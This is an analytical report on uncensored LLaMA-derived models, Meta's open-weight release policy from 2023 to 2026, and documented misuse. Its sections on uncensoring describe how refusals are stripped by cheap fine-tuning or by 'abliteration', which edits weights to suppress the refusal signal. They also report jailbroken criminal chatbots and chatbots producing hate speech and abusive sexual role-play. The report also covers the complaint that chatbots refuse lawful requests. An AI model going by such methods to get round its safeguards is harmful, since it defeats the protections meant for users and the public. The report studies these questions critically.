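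Hartford left out refusals like this one and answers he considered biased, and otherwise repeated WizardLM's training on plain LLaMA. He released the model in three sizes, and also released a similar version of a model called Wizard-Vicuna. By his own account, he took LLaMA-7B from a Hugging Face account that was not Meta's. He also uploaded finished models, which Meta's licence did not allow. His models therefore depended more on the leak than Alpaca or Vicuna did. Another user soon compressed the largest WizardLM model to between two and eight bits per weight, for use on gaming cards and ordinary processors, and released it as *Eric Hartford's 'uncensored' WizardLM 30B GGML*.

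### The makers' arguments and the objections

Hartford objected to refusals by models running on his own machine. "It's my computer, it should do what I want", he wrote, comparing it to his toaster and his car. He thought OpenAI's choices were "actually pretty good" for public chatbots, and he agreed that spreading instructions for bombs was not a worthy goal. According to the 13B model's page, now under the account cognitivecomputations, users are responsible for the model's output, as they are for what they do with a knife, a gun, a lighter or a car. The comparison resolves little, because most countries license drivers and many license gun owners.

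Hartford also thought that ChatGPT's answers reflected American popular culture and a progressive outlook, and that Republicans, Democrats, Christians and Muslims each deserved their own model. He argued for no safety training rather than several kinds because he thought each group needed to start from an assistant without refusals and could then add its own rules. One reader asked how he could recognise biased answers without replacing them with his own bias. The question was reasonable, because a refusal is fairly easy to spot but somebody has to decide which opinions count as biased.

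His most practical argument was that chatbots often refused lawful requests. A novelist may need characters who murder and torture, as in *Game of Thrones*. Adults may want erotic role-play, and a person may wonder how a bomb works without wanting to build one. Others have since added professional uses. In WYSU's NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the head of an AI security company mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a counterterrorism researcher suggests that police could simulate attacks. The developer of a program that removes refusals told NPR that he feared a world where only the powerful had unrestricted models.

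Critics worried more about what other people would do with such models. *‘RedPilled AI’* (Siegel, 2023) described 4chan users who had LLaMA producing antisemitic conspiracy theories within two weeks of the leak. They also made chatbots that caricatured black women and young left-wing activists, and others that wrote violent pornography. Siegel feared that a chatbot that always agreed with an extremist would act as an echo chamber. Siegel also wrote that a version of Wizard-Vicuna would advise people on joining the Islamic State. In July 2023, The New York Times reported similar fears about child sexual abuse material, hate and lies, in a story summarised by the First Amendment Coalition. The story cited the psychologist Gary Marcus on how easily someone could retrain an uncensored chatbot to tell one false story in endless variations.

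Siegel's examples show that people wanted to produce this material and managed to, but not that it radicalised anyone, which he presents as a forecast. He also wrote that 4chan users had bypassed LLaMA's "built-in safety features", but LLaMA had no such features. Some of the characters he described ran on Character.AI, a commercial website, so their makers did not need LLaMA.

Hartford was unimpressed by his critics, so he asked GPT-4 to argue against him. He published its reply with a note saying that both sides had a point but his argument was "stronger and, of course, correct" (Hartford, in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*).

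### Role-play and companion chatbots

Role-play accounted for a good deal of the demand for these models. One reader told Hartford that, whatever he said about justice, everyone knew he just wanted erotic role-play. Llanamon's torrent had appeared in a 4chan thread called AI Chatbot General, where people tested how well the latest chatbots could play a character, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. Users there wrote a guide to running LLaMA at home, with instructions for connecting it to the fiction-writing program KoboldAI.

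Before LLaMA, these people used weaker models such as Pygmalion-6B, which was built on EleutherAI's GPT-J for conversations with fictional characters. People had downloaded it about three million times by July 2025 (Lin, Li and colleagues, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 2025). So even before the leak, users wanted a chatbot that would stay in character through a sex scene or a murder, and the leak gave them a better model to build on.

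Some people built businesses on uncensored models. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications running on such models. The main uses included erotic role-play and storytelling, unrestricted chat, and help with hacking. One companion service, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

Role-play looks much less important in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the security company 10a Labs. Of 1,643 GitHub projects that used or recommended an uncensored model, it classified 37% as general chatbots and only 92, or about 6%, as erotic role-play or storytelling. It classified a quarter of all the projects as malicious by design. The study probably understates role-play, because a person who wants to talk to a fictional character can load a model into an existing program without publishing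 any code on GitHub.

### Llama 2-Chat and the removal of trained refusals

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 as both base models and chat versions. The base models again had no trained refusals. Meta had trained the chat versions further to be helpful and safe, partly on people's preferences between answers, as its *Model Details* explains. Developers could now get an uncensored Llama either by starting from the base model and never teaching it to refuse, much as Hartford had done, or by starting from the chat version and undoing part of that training.

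The second way was cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites one team that removed most of the safety training from a 70B model for less than $200. Another got Llama 2 to comply with nearly everything it had refused, after about an hour of computing on a consumer graphics card. Both teams used further fine-tuning. A newer approach, abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress the internal signal that leads a model to refuse.

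Llama 2-Chat gave people who disliked refusals new reasons to complain. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) reports tests of Llama models on non-toxic prompts, in which safety training reduced helpfulness more for some demographic groups than for others. Safety training, which was partly meant to protect people in those groups, could therefore give them worse service. Ollama advertised an uncensored Llama 2 with much lighter examples. According to a summary by Plushcap, the model gave straightforward answers about a scene in *Titanic* and a recipe for spicy mayonnaise.

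Abliteration at first required a specialist. A free program automated it in late 2025, and 10a Labs found that new uncensored models, not counting repackaged copies, rose from about 89 a month to 338. The number of people making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. In May 2026, NPR found over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024. Many of those must be copies, since 10a Labs had found only 3,471 original uncensored models of all kinds two months earlier.

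### How many there are

Three studies have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face, with quite different definitions.

| Study | Counted up to | How it identified models | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | links to other models and to training data | 11,598 | about 179 million |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | words in names, tags and descriptions | 8,608 | 43 million |
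| 10a Labs | March 2026 | keywords and known makers, sorted by GPT-5 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | not given |

Lin and colleagues mapped which models derived from which, and trained a neural network to infer from a model's relatives whether it had safeguards. They tested 84 of the models it picked out and judged all of them uncensored. But they counted any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, including base models that never had any, so the original LLaMA would also qualify. The download total in the table is their average of 15,461 per model multiplied by the number of models. Mistral-7B, a French base model, accounts for 20 million of it, and four old EleutherAI base models for another 30 million.

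Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored", which excluded most plain base models. His search terms also included "roleplay", so he may have counted some role-play models whose makers had not changed the models' refusal behavior. Hugging Face counts a download again each time someone fetches the same model on a new machine, so the 43 million downloads do not represent 43 million people. For comparison, one ordinary Qwen model had 38 million downloads at the time, and the site held more than two million models.

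10a Labs had GPT-5 sort 17,727 search results and discarded 30% of them as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample of the rest by hand. The company counted only models published since January 2024, so Hartford's first models are missing. It counted compressed copies separately from new models and found 2.4 copies for each original. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of those accounts, which had published 936 copies, but other people's copies of the same models remain. Copies of LLaMA also stayed online after Meta sent takedown notices in 2023.

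Llama was the most common starting point over the whole period. Sokhansanj attributed 4,386 of his 8,608 models to it, or 51%, but he identified them partly by architecture, and some other companies' models have the same architecture as Llama. In the 10a Labs count, Llama's share works out at about 30%. Like other developers, the makers of uncensored models have shifted towards Qwen. Chinese base models accounted for 1% of new uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have stayed between 43% and 51% since. 10a Labs attributed this to Qwen's general popularity, since several of the most productive makers still mostly used Western models.

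The leak's contribution to these totals is hard to isolate. Lin and colleagues found 42 new models in April 2023, the month after the leak, and 872 in March 2025. The leak could explain growth that began in April 2023, but so could the general excitement that followed ChatGPT. By the time most of these models appeared, their makers could choose among several strong base models that companies had released openly. Hartford moved on to a family called Dolphin, which 30% of the GitHub projects used. Venice.ai, a company selling access to AI models, commissioned a Dolphin version built on a Mistral model.

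The number of models is also a poor guide to how much people use them. New GitHub projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Most of that growth came before the automated program multiplied the number of models. 10a Labs attributed the growth to the spread of Ollama, whose catalogue includes uncensored models.

### Willingness and ability

Uncensoring makes a model more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj put 50 such requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. For requests for harmful instructions, which included writing phishing messages, compliance was almost zero among the unmodified models and more than 75% among the modified ones. The two groups were not matched pairs, so the choice of models may account for part of the 61-point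 overall gap, but it is very unlikely to account for all of it.

A model counted as complying if it gave at least part of what the user asked for, even if the answer was wrong, so a confident but useless recipe for an explosive would pass. Model size made no consistent difference to compliance, and one model with 14 billion parameters complied more often than several much larger ones. Larger models generally give more accurate answers, as the LLaMA family's exam scores had shown, so the test probably measured only whether a model would answer.

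Lin and colleagues also tried to measure the content. Uncensored models answered 69% of the study's harmful prompts without using a typical refusal phrase, compared with 23% for ordinary models. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the answers at 4.24 out of five for the uncensored models and 1.94 for the ordinary ones. If these ratings cover every answer, many of the uncensored models' supposed refusals must have been harmful answers with a disclaimer attached, because even if 69% of answers had scored five and the rest one, the average would be only about 3.8. The ratings measure harmfulness, not accuracy, so an offensive answer could score highly without containing any correct information.

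Removing refusals probably adds little or no knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their knowledge in the original training, before developers teach them to refuse. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues similarly found that training LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers changed its style but not its general knowledge. These findings suggest that an uncensored LLaMA-13B could tell a would-be poisoner about as much as the original LLaMA-13B could, but none of the three studies compared a model with its uncensored version on the same test of dangerous knowledge.

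It also applies only to the removal of refusals. Some developers also train a model on harmful material, which can teach it something new, just as training on short factual answers had made LLaMA-13B better at factual questions. A model's label seldom shows which kind of training it had, and the counts above include both.

For a person who cannot get past a refusal, a model that refuses to answer is no more useful than one that lacks the information. Uncensoring therefore matters most to people with little skill, and it matters more as the underlying models improve. A model that complies with harmful requests can also do harm without providing any expertise. Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher NPR interviewed, was less troubled by the information in the answers than by their cheerfulness. He said some abliterated models called a plan to build a bomb a great idea, and he worried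 about how that would affect someone who had nobody else to talk to.

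## Meta's release policy after the leak (2023 to 2026)

In March 2023 Meta told Vice that sending LLaMA only to approved researchers still struck the right balance. In July it released Llama 2 for almost anyone, including businesses, to download, and it published the weights of a new Llama generation in each of the next two years. It kept its first Muse model closed in April 2026, then started publishing weights again in August. By December 2026 it was giving some models away and selling access to stronger ones.

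### The senators' letter

When LLaMA leaked, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attacks", as Goldman recounts. Three months later, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the top Democrat and Republican on the Senate's subcommittee for privacy, technology and the law, shared that concern in a letter to Zuckerberg dated 6 June 2023. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model.

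The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks, arguing that Meta had handed out the complete model with so few protections that it "should have known" the files would spread. They also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

They did not oppose open models in general. They wrote that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can download, and that closed AI could entrench a few large companies. But they argued that a company can change a model on its own servers when people abuse it, while a downloaded model stays available to criminals permanently.

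Most of the senators' evidence about LLaMA concerned the text it would produce. LLaMA wrote a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This fairly described what the public could now get, but it compared a finished chatbot with a base model that Meta had never trained to refuse anything. The senators had only two examples of what people had done with LLaMA. Some had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate their conversations on the app, and Stanford had taken down its Alpaca demonstration after the chatbot gave false and troubling answers.

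Their examples from other AI systems were more serious, but some did not support their case. They cited pornographic deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, but also malware and phishing campaigns written with ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI had never released. They wrote that such deepfakes feature women 96% of the time, but the headline in their footnote gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

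The senators also overstated their case when they wrote that Meta "appears not to have even considered" the ethics of its release. Meta's researchers had tested the models for toxicity and bias, and The New York Times later reported that its lawyers had warned about misuse. But none of the published tests examined what might happen if the weights leaked.

The senators ended the letter with nine questions and gave Meta nine days to answer. They wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers, and whether it would withhold a model above some level of ability. They also asked whether the spread of LLaMA had changed Meta's policies on sharing models, a subject Zuckerberg discussed publicly that month.

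### Zuckerberg's account in June 2023

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Mark Zuckerberg*, Fridman suggested that Meta had probably anticipated the leak. Zuckerberg replied only that Meta had shared the model with researchers. He later said that because it had gone to so many of them, "it did leave the building". He did not seem much troubled by this. He said companies knew they were not supposed to put LLaMA into commercial products, and reputable ones had respected that.

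Zuckerberg said that Meta had put off "a bunch of questions" about releasing LLaMA commercially by releasing the first version only for research. When Fridman asked whether the next version would be open, Zuckerberg said that "the question is how to do it". He had nothing to announce, but he spoke as if some kind of open release was likely.

He also named benefits Meta had gained from other people's work on LLaMA. He said llama.cpp let Meta run its own copies with much less computing power, and that Meta was learning from outsiders' fine-tuning methods, including those of a Berkeley project. He compared this to the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its server designs. Other companies had adopted and improved them, which made Meta's own servers more efficient. He added that openness helped with recruitment, because many of the best researchers want to be able to share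 their work.

Zuckerberg said that much of the work on the next version went into making it as "aligned and responsible as possible". He thought models like LLaMA were safe to share because they were much weaker than the best closed ones. He believed the largest models from OpenAI and Google had about ten times as many parameters. He said he would want to think harder about releasing anything close to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Meta's current position, he said, did not cover everything it might build.

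### Llama 2

Meta's executives were still arguing that summer about how widely to release Llama 2. LeCun and Pineau wanted a wide release, much as LeCun had before LLaMA. Opponents asked how Meta could charge for something customers were used to getting for free, and what would happen if somebody used the model for a hacking spree. Ahmad Al-Dahle, whom Zuckerberg had put in charge of a new generative-AI team after the first LLaMA, told Goldman that Zuckerberg consulted people on every side. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg then said, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

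Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, and described it as free for research and commercial use. Hobbyists had already had the leaked LLaMA weights for four months without Meta's permission. The release changed more for companies that complied with licences, because they could now build products on a Llama model.

Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. A start-up that passed that number later would keep its rights, so the clause affected only companies that were already very large, most of them Meta's competitors. Meta also withheld the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which coined the term "open source", later accused Meta of confusing users by applying the term to Llama. Clegg compared such critics to people who insist that only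 vinyl gives good sound.

The chat versions of Llama 2 were trained to refuse some requests, which partly addressed the senators' complaint that LLaMA would write a note posing as someone's son asking for money. The senators' main objection still stood, because anyone could also download the base models, and Meta could not take them back.

### Llama 3.1 and the business case for openness

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks. This weakened one of Zuckerberg's 2023 arguments, that Llama was safe to share because it was far behind. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with him and later became a major funder of AI safety research, told Goldman that he was not against open models but did not think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful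 versions".

In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg gave his reasons for releasing Llama openly, several of them commercial. Apple and Google had for years controlled the phones and app stores through which Meta reaches its users, and he did not want another company to have similar power over AI. He also hoped that Llama would become an industry standard, as the free operating system Linux had. Fortune (2025) explains that most laboratories avoid open releases because rivals can copy or adapt the model. Zuckerberg argued that Meta had less to lose because its revenue did not depend on selling access to AI models.

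Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, told Goldman that Zuckerberg also wanted to keep one or two companies from controlling all access to AI, and could do so by giving away the core technology. If a good model is free, rivals cannot charge as much for theirs.

Abhishek Nagaraj, who teaches at Berkeley's business school, called Meta's strategy "the big puzzle" and said it was hard to justify on economic grounds alone. Meta expected to spend as much as $40 billion on capital projects in 2024, and some investors could not see how a free model would help pay for that.

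Many developers adopted Llama, and people had downloaded its models more than 600 million times by November 2024. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman that over 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. Lambert and Brand later found that Llama's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face peaked at 44%. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is wide enough to make the 90% look doubtful.

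### Llama 4 and the first closed model

Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but they disappointed many developers. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* says Meta's leadership in open models ended with that reception, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba took a large share of downloads. That summer Zuckerberg created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, as chief AI officer.

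In July 2025 Zuckerberg again raised the reservation he had mentioned to Fridman. He wrote that superintelligence would bring new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Dataconomy quoted a Meta spokesperson who called the company's position on open models "unchanged". The spokesperson said Meta had never released everything it built and expected to train "a mix of open and closed models".

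Meta released the new division's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama. But Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include open models. Two days earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that Meta planned to release open versions eventually, but first wanted to decide which parts to keep for itself and to check that the models would not add new kinds of safety risk.

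### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta resumed open releases of its main models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, more than a year after Llama 4. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) describes Muse Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run on a personal computer. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use by companies of any size and is more permissive than any Llama licence had been.

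Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. He told Axios in an interview that he worried more about centralised control of AI than about any of the specific dangers others discuss (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). In the essay, he argued that even a one-month delay to American releases could let foreign models get ahead. He added that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them.

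Meta's August announcements followed a plan that Axios had described four months earlier, and Zuckerberg had promised open Muse models when the first one launched. These dates do not really support Futurum Group's account, which called the announcements a "five-day reversal" and reasoned that a company that changes strategy within a working week is probably reacting to something. Meta may well have chosen the moment for political or competitive reasons.

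Reports differed on what Meta had promised for Muse Spark 1.2, a much larger model. Axios wrote that Meta would release the weights of "a version of" it in the coming weeks. An Associated Press story about the essay, carried by ABC News (2026), said only that developers would get access to it, which could have meant a paid service. In early September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. According to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of 1.3 but still planned to publish those of 1.2. Constantin also noted that publishing the weights of such a powerful model might do little to ease Meta's legal obligations in Europe, because the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk".

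On 15 October, nine weeks after the essay, Meta published the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) does not say which version of Muse Spark the model came from. Some observers took it for a version of 1.3 that safety training had damaged. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thought it was much more likely to be 1.2 with extra safety training, which would mean a loss of only one point on a widely used index of model ability. He was almost certainly right. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) gives the version in its title, and an image file on Meta's own page is named "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights". Axios' wording was therefore accurate, since Meta released a version of 1.2 and not the model it was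 already running.

Meta promoted the model as something people could run at home on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. The weights would take up 1,632 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so only a compressed copy would fit, such as an 8-bit copy at 816 GB.

The licence is much stricter than Muse Glimmer's. Lambert reports that a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement to deploy the model, and that products built on it must display "Built with Muse". These conditions also apply to derivative models and to the model's output, so it is unclear whether developers may safely train other models on that output. The restrictions on output are in tension with Zuckerberg's August essay, in which he defended training one model on another's output and wrote that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and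 Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

Meta has kept its strongest models closed. A few days before Muse Spark Open, it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models so far, according to KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*. On 9 November it added a small, cheap model, Muse Ember. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and does not mention downloadable weights. Muse Spark Open therefore appears to be Meta's latest open language model as of early December 2026.

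| Date | Model | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | approved researchers only, until the leak |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | open, Meta's own licence |
| April and July 2024 | Llama 3 and 3.1 | open, Meta's own licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | open, Meta's own licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | open, Apache 2.0 |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | undecided at launch |
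| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | open, Meta's own licence |
| November 2026 | Muse Ember | closed |

### How far the leak caused the change in 2023

Later accounts often omit the months when Meta tried to restrict access to LLaMA. Fortune (2026), for instance, wrote that Meta launched the open-weight Llama family in February 2023, as if Meta had planned openness from the start. Meta changed its policy between February and July, and the leak happened in that period, so it is natural to suspect that the leak led to the change.

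LeCun told Goldman that the demand for the leaked model surprised him and other leaders. He said people wrote to him, Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, urging them to open it, and some thought it could create an entire industry, "like a new internet". In response, the leaders held weekly calls to debate whether to open the next version.

The leak also strengthened the case for openness. In January LeCun could only predict that outsiders would improve an open model, but by June Zuckerberg could point to llama.cpp, which was saving Meta money. The lawyers' case against openness had become weaker. They had feared that Meta would take the blame if criminals used an open model, but two senators were now blaming it for a model it had tried to restrict. When Clegg compared the restrictions to Swiss cheese, he was conceding that they had failed to prevent the leak and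 had still brought Meta criticism.

There are good reasons not to give the leak too much credit. One is that this account comes from LeCun, who had wanted an open release all along. When Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013, LeCun's first question was whether Facebook would publish its AI work. He also gave this account in late 2024, when Llama looked like a great success and widespread demand from developers was a flattering explanation for it.

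Meta already favoured openness before the leak. It had released Galactica and most of the OPT models openly. ChatGPT had made it look far behind, and it already had commercial reasons to prevent another company from controlling AI. Llama 2's model card dates the model's training to between January and July 2023, so Meta had probably started on a successor before the leak, though the dates don't show which licence it planned to use. Zuckerberg described the commercial question as one that Meta had postponed, which suggests that it would have come up again even without the leak.

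Meta could have learned about much of the demand for LLaMA without the leak. More than 100,000 people applied for the model through the official form. Stanford and LMSYS seem to have used copies from Meta to build Alpaca and Vicuna, and Meta's executives would have seen from those models what outsiders could do. Without the leak, they would have seen less of the hobbyists' work and might have found it easier to keep approving applicants one at a time.

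Companies that wanted LLaMA could not safely build a business on leaked files from a torrent. Goldman gives the examples of a law firm that wants to train and own a specialised model, and a health-care company that has to control its data. By making LLaMA famous, the leak probably increased the number of companies asking for a licence that only Meta could give.

The leak probably made the July decision easier and may have brought it forward. Meta would probably have opened a Llama model at some point without it, since the main supporters of openness, the business reasons and the pressure from OpenAI were already there. Notes from the weekly calls, or a draft licence for Llama 2 from before March, could strengthen or weaken this conclusion.

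### Meta's later changes of course

The leak did not commit Meta to openness permanently, because between April 2025 and August 2026 the company did not publish the weights of any of its main language models. Its business and its competitors explain its later decisions better than the leak does. Siegler, in a commentary on the August announcements, doubted that Meta would have talked much about openness if it had been in the lead, or if OpenAI and Anthropic had still been far ahead. This seems plausible for 2026 but does not fit 2023, when Meta was far behind and chose openness partly to catch up.

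The number of good free models may explain more. In 2023 there were hardly any that a person or small company could run, so Meta could gain a large following by supplying them. By 2025 Chinese companies were giving away strong models, and another one from Meta would have attracted less attention. American open models were weak in comparison, which left Meta an opening at home. Lambert wrote in October 2026 that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Beam, from the start-up Reflection, had been announced but not yet released. Zuckerberg's emphasis on keeping America ahead of China fits this explanation, although he would have had political reasons to write that anyway.

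Safety explains the changes less well. If the growing power of AI had been Meta's main reason for keeping Muse Spark closed in April, it is hard to see why Meta published a presumably stronger version six months later. Meta could answer that it had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training and found that the model met the thresholds in its own risk framework. But other people can undo such training cheaply, as they did with Llama 2-Chat.

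Zuckerberg also wrote in the 2024 essay that open releases did not undercut Meta's revenue. Meta now charges developers for access to its models, so a free model can compete with a paid one. The new licence reflects this change. In 2023, Meta used the 700-million-user clause to keep Llama 2 from its largest rivals, while the $20 million threshold for Muse Spark Open applies to much smaller companies that might pay. Lambert notes that other developers of open models use similar terms to get a share of revenue from businesses that resell access.

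Meta has since released none of its main language models under LLaMA's original arrangement, in which the company sent complete weights to approved researchers and expected them not to share the weights. The leak is an obvious reason not to repeat this, but Meta might have dropped the arrangement anyway, because a research-only release brings in no revenue and attracts few developers.

Meta now also seeks the support of the people who first got LLaMA without its permission. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, it defended the freedom to run advanced models "wherever, including at home", and listed llama.cpp among the programs that could run the model on release day.

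## Documented misuse (2023 to 2026)

In the week after the leak, people who had followed it closely disagreed about how much harm LLaMA's misuse would cause. The Verge reported that Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect a wave of personalised spam and phishing, and wrote that "open sourcing these models was a terrible idea". Presser expected little harm. He told The Verge that using a language model for evil "takes talent, dedication, and time", which bad actors tend to lack. He conceded that someone could connect one to a telephone and have it call grandmothers all day to trick them out of their bank details, but he thought the benefits would outweigh the harm by at least ten to one.

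In Normal Tech's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that GPT-J and similar models had been public for years, yet they knew of no malicious use outside a research study. They called a use malicious only if it was intended to harm the recipient. This excluded students' essays and the machine-written stories flooding a science-fiction magazine, which people could produce with ChatGPT anyway. They wrote that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after "the next few months".

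Kapoor and Narayanan expected few such reports because criminals could already produce lies easily. A spammer's main difficulty, they argued, was finding the few people who would fall for a scam. They cited a paper arguing that Nigerian scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, to put off everyone but the gullible. Jenna Burrell, who had spent years studying the scammers in person, objected that nothing she had seen supported this, and Kapoor and Narayanan added a correction. They also thought that the biggest threat was a chatbot's ability to hold a personalised conversation with its victim, which is close to the telephone scam that Presser described.

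The record up to December 2026 contains a fair amount of misuse, but little of it resembles Ladish's forecast for LLaMA. People used the original model mainly for offensive text and sexual role-play, and a group in China built a military chatbot on it. The criminal tools that researchers examined in 2023 mostly relied on OpenAI's models. AI-assisted hacking rose sharply in late 2026, but by then attackers had far stronger models than LLaMA.

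### Offensive text, dating and sexual role-play

Some of the first cases came from a Discord server. Vice's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot* reported that more than 350 people had joined Alfredo Ortega's server, where he had set up a bot called BasedGPT in March 2023. The bot ranked ethnic groups from worst to best and defended the use of a racial slur. When Vice asked who won the Second World War, it replied "40,579,371" and then generated a question about whether the war had been bloody. Ortega said that nobody could really hold a conversation with it.

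Vice treated BasedGPT as a product of the leak, although Ortega said he had obtained his copy of LLaMA legitimately. Most of the bot's users were looking for this kind of text, and they could probably have got something similar from GPT-J.

Users of Ortega's bot also used it to write Tinder messages, according to Vice's *People Trying to Use Facebook’s Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches*. They pasted a match's messages into the bot, then pasted its reply back into Tinder. One suggested opening was "Hey, I like your dog." Vice did not know whether anyone had got a date this way. The senators' letter to Meta cited this article as evidence that people had used LLaMA to "automate conversations on Tinder", but the article describes no automation, only Ortega's prediction that it was "just a matter of time".

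This did not require LLaMA either. In Vice's tests, GPT-4 wrote better Tinder profiles, and Vice had already reported on an app called CupidBot that used chatbots to talk to women on men's behalf. Recipients might reasonably have felt deceived, but the senders wanted a date and were not trying to hurt anyone.

The antisemitic chatbots on 4chan come closer to malicious use. Siegel worried that extremists would eventually use such bots to pose as real people in chat rooms and on social media. He gave no example of anyone doing this, and his evidence was mostly screenshots from the forum.

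In June 2023 the Washington Post reported on Allie, a chatbot built on LLaMA that plays an 18-year-old woman and sometimes acts out rape and abuse. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 578*. Futurism was not very surprised, since people were already using other models for sexual conversation. Allie's anonymous maker said that commercial chatbots were too heavily censored for the conversations he wanted, and that he could not think of a safer outlet than text role-play with no other human involved.

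That defence is weaker when the characters are children. Fortune described a subscription service offering more than 500 sexual scenarios of this kind, and said a growing number of sites did the same. It interviewed 18 AI developers and founders, and concluded that OpenAI first spurred the trade in uncensored AI and that Meta's release of Llama then accelerated it. The senators' letter cites an earlier Vice report that ChatGPT had produced sexual material about children when asked for certain adult scenarios.

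LLaMA made the clearest difference in sexual role-play. OpenAI tried to prevent this use, and the older open models were noticeably worse. With LLaMA, no company could read users' conversations or close their accounts.

### Criminal chatbots

The most detailed evidence about crime comes from *Malla*, a 2024 study by Lin, Liao and colleagues. They searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, dating from November 2022 to October 2023, and found 14 services that sold chatbots for writing malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They also found 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT that would do the same work. Both are ordinary websites where anyone can publish a bot by choosing a model and writing instructions for it.

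Poe and FlowGPT display which model each bot uses. Only two of the 198 used a descendant of LLaMA.

| Model behind the free bots | Developer | Weights | Bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | closed | 174 |
| Claude Instant | Anthropic | closed | 14 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | closed | 6 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | closed | 2 |
| Pygmalion-13B | PygmalionAI, from LLaMA-13B | open | 2 |

PygmalionAI had fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, mainly for role-play, on data that included sexual material. Tech Policy Press wrote that two criminal services used this model, but both were free bots on FlowGPT. The other 196 free bots used closed models, most with a jailbreak, instructions written to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules.

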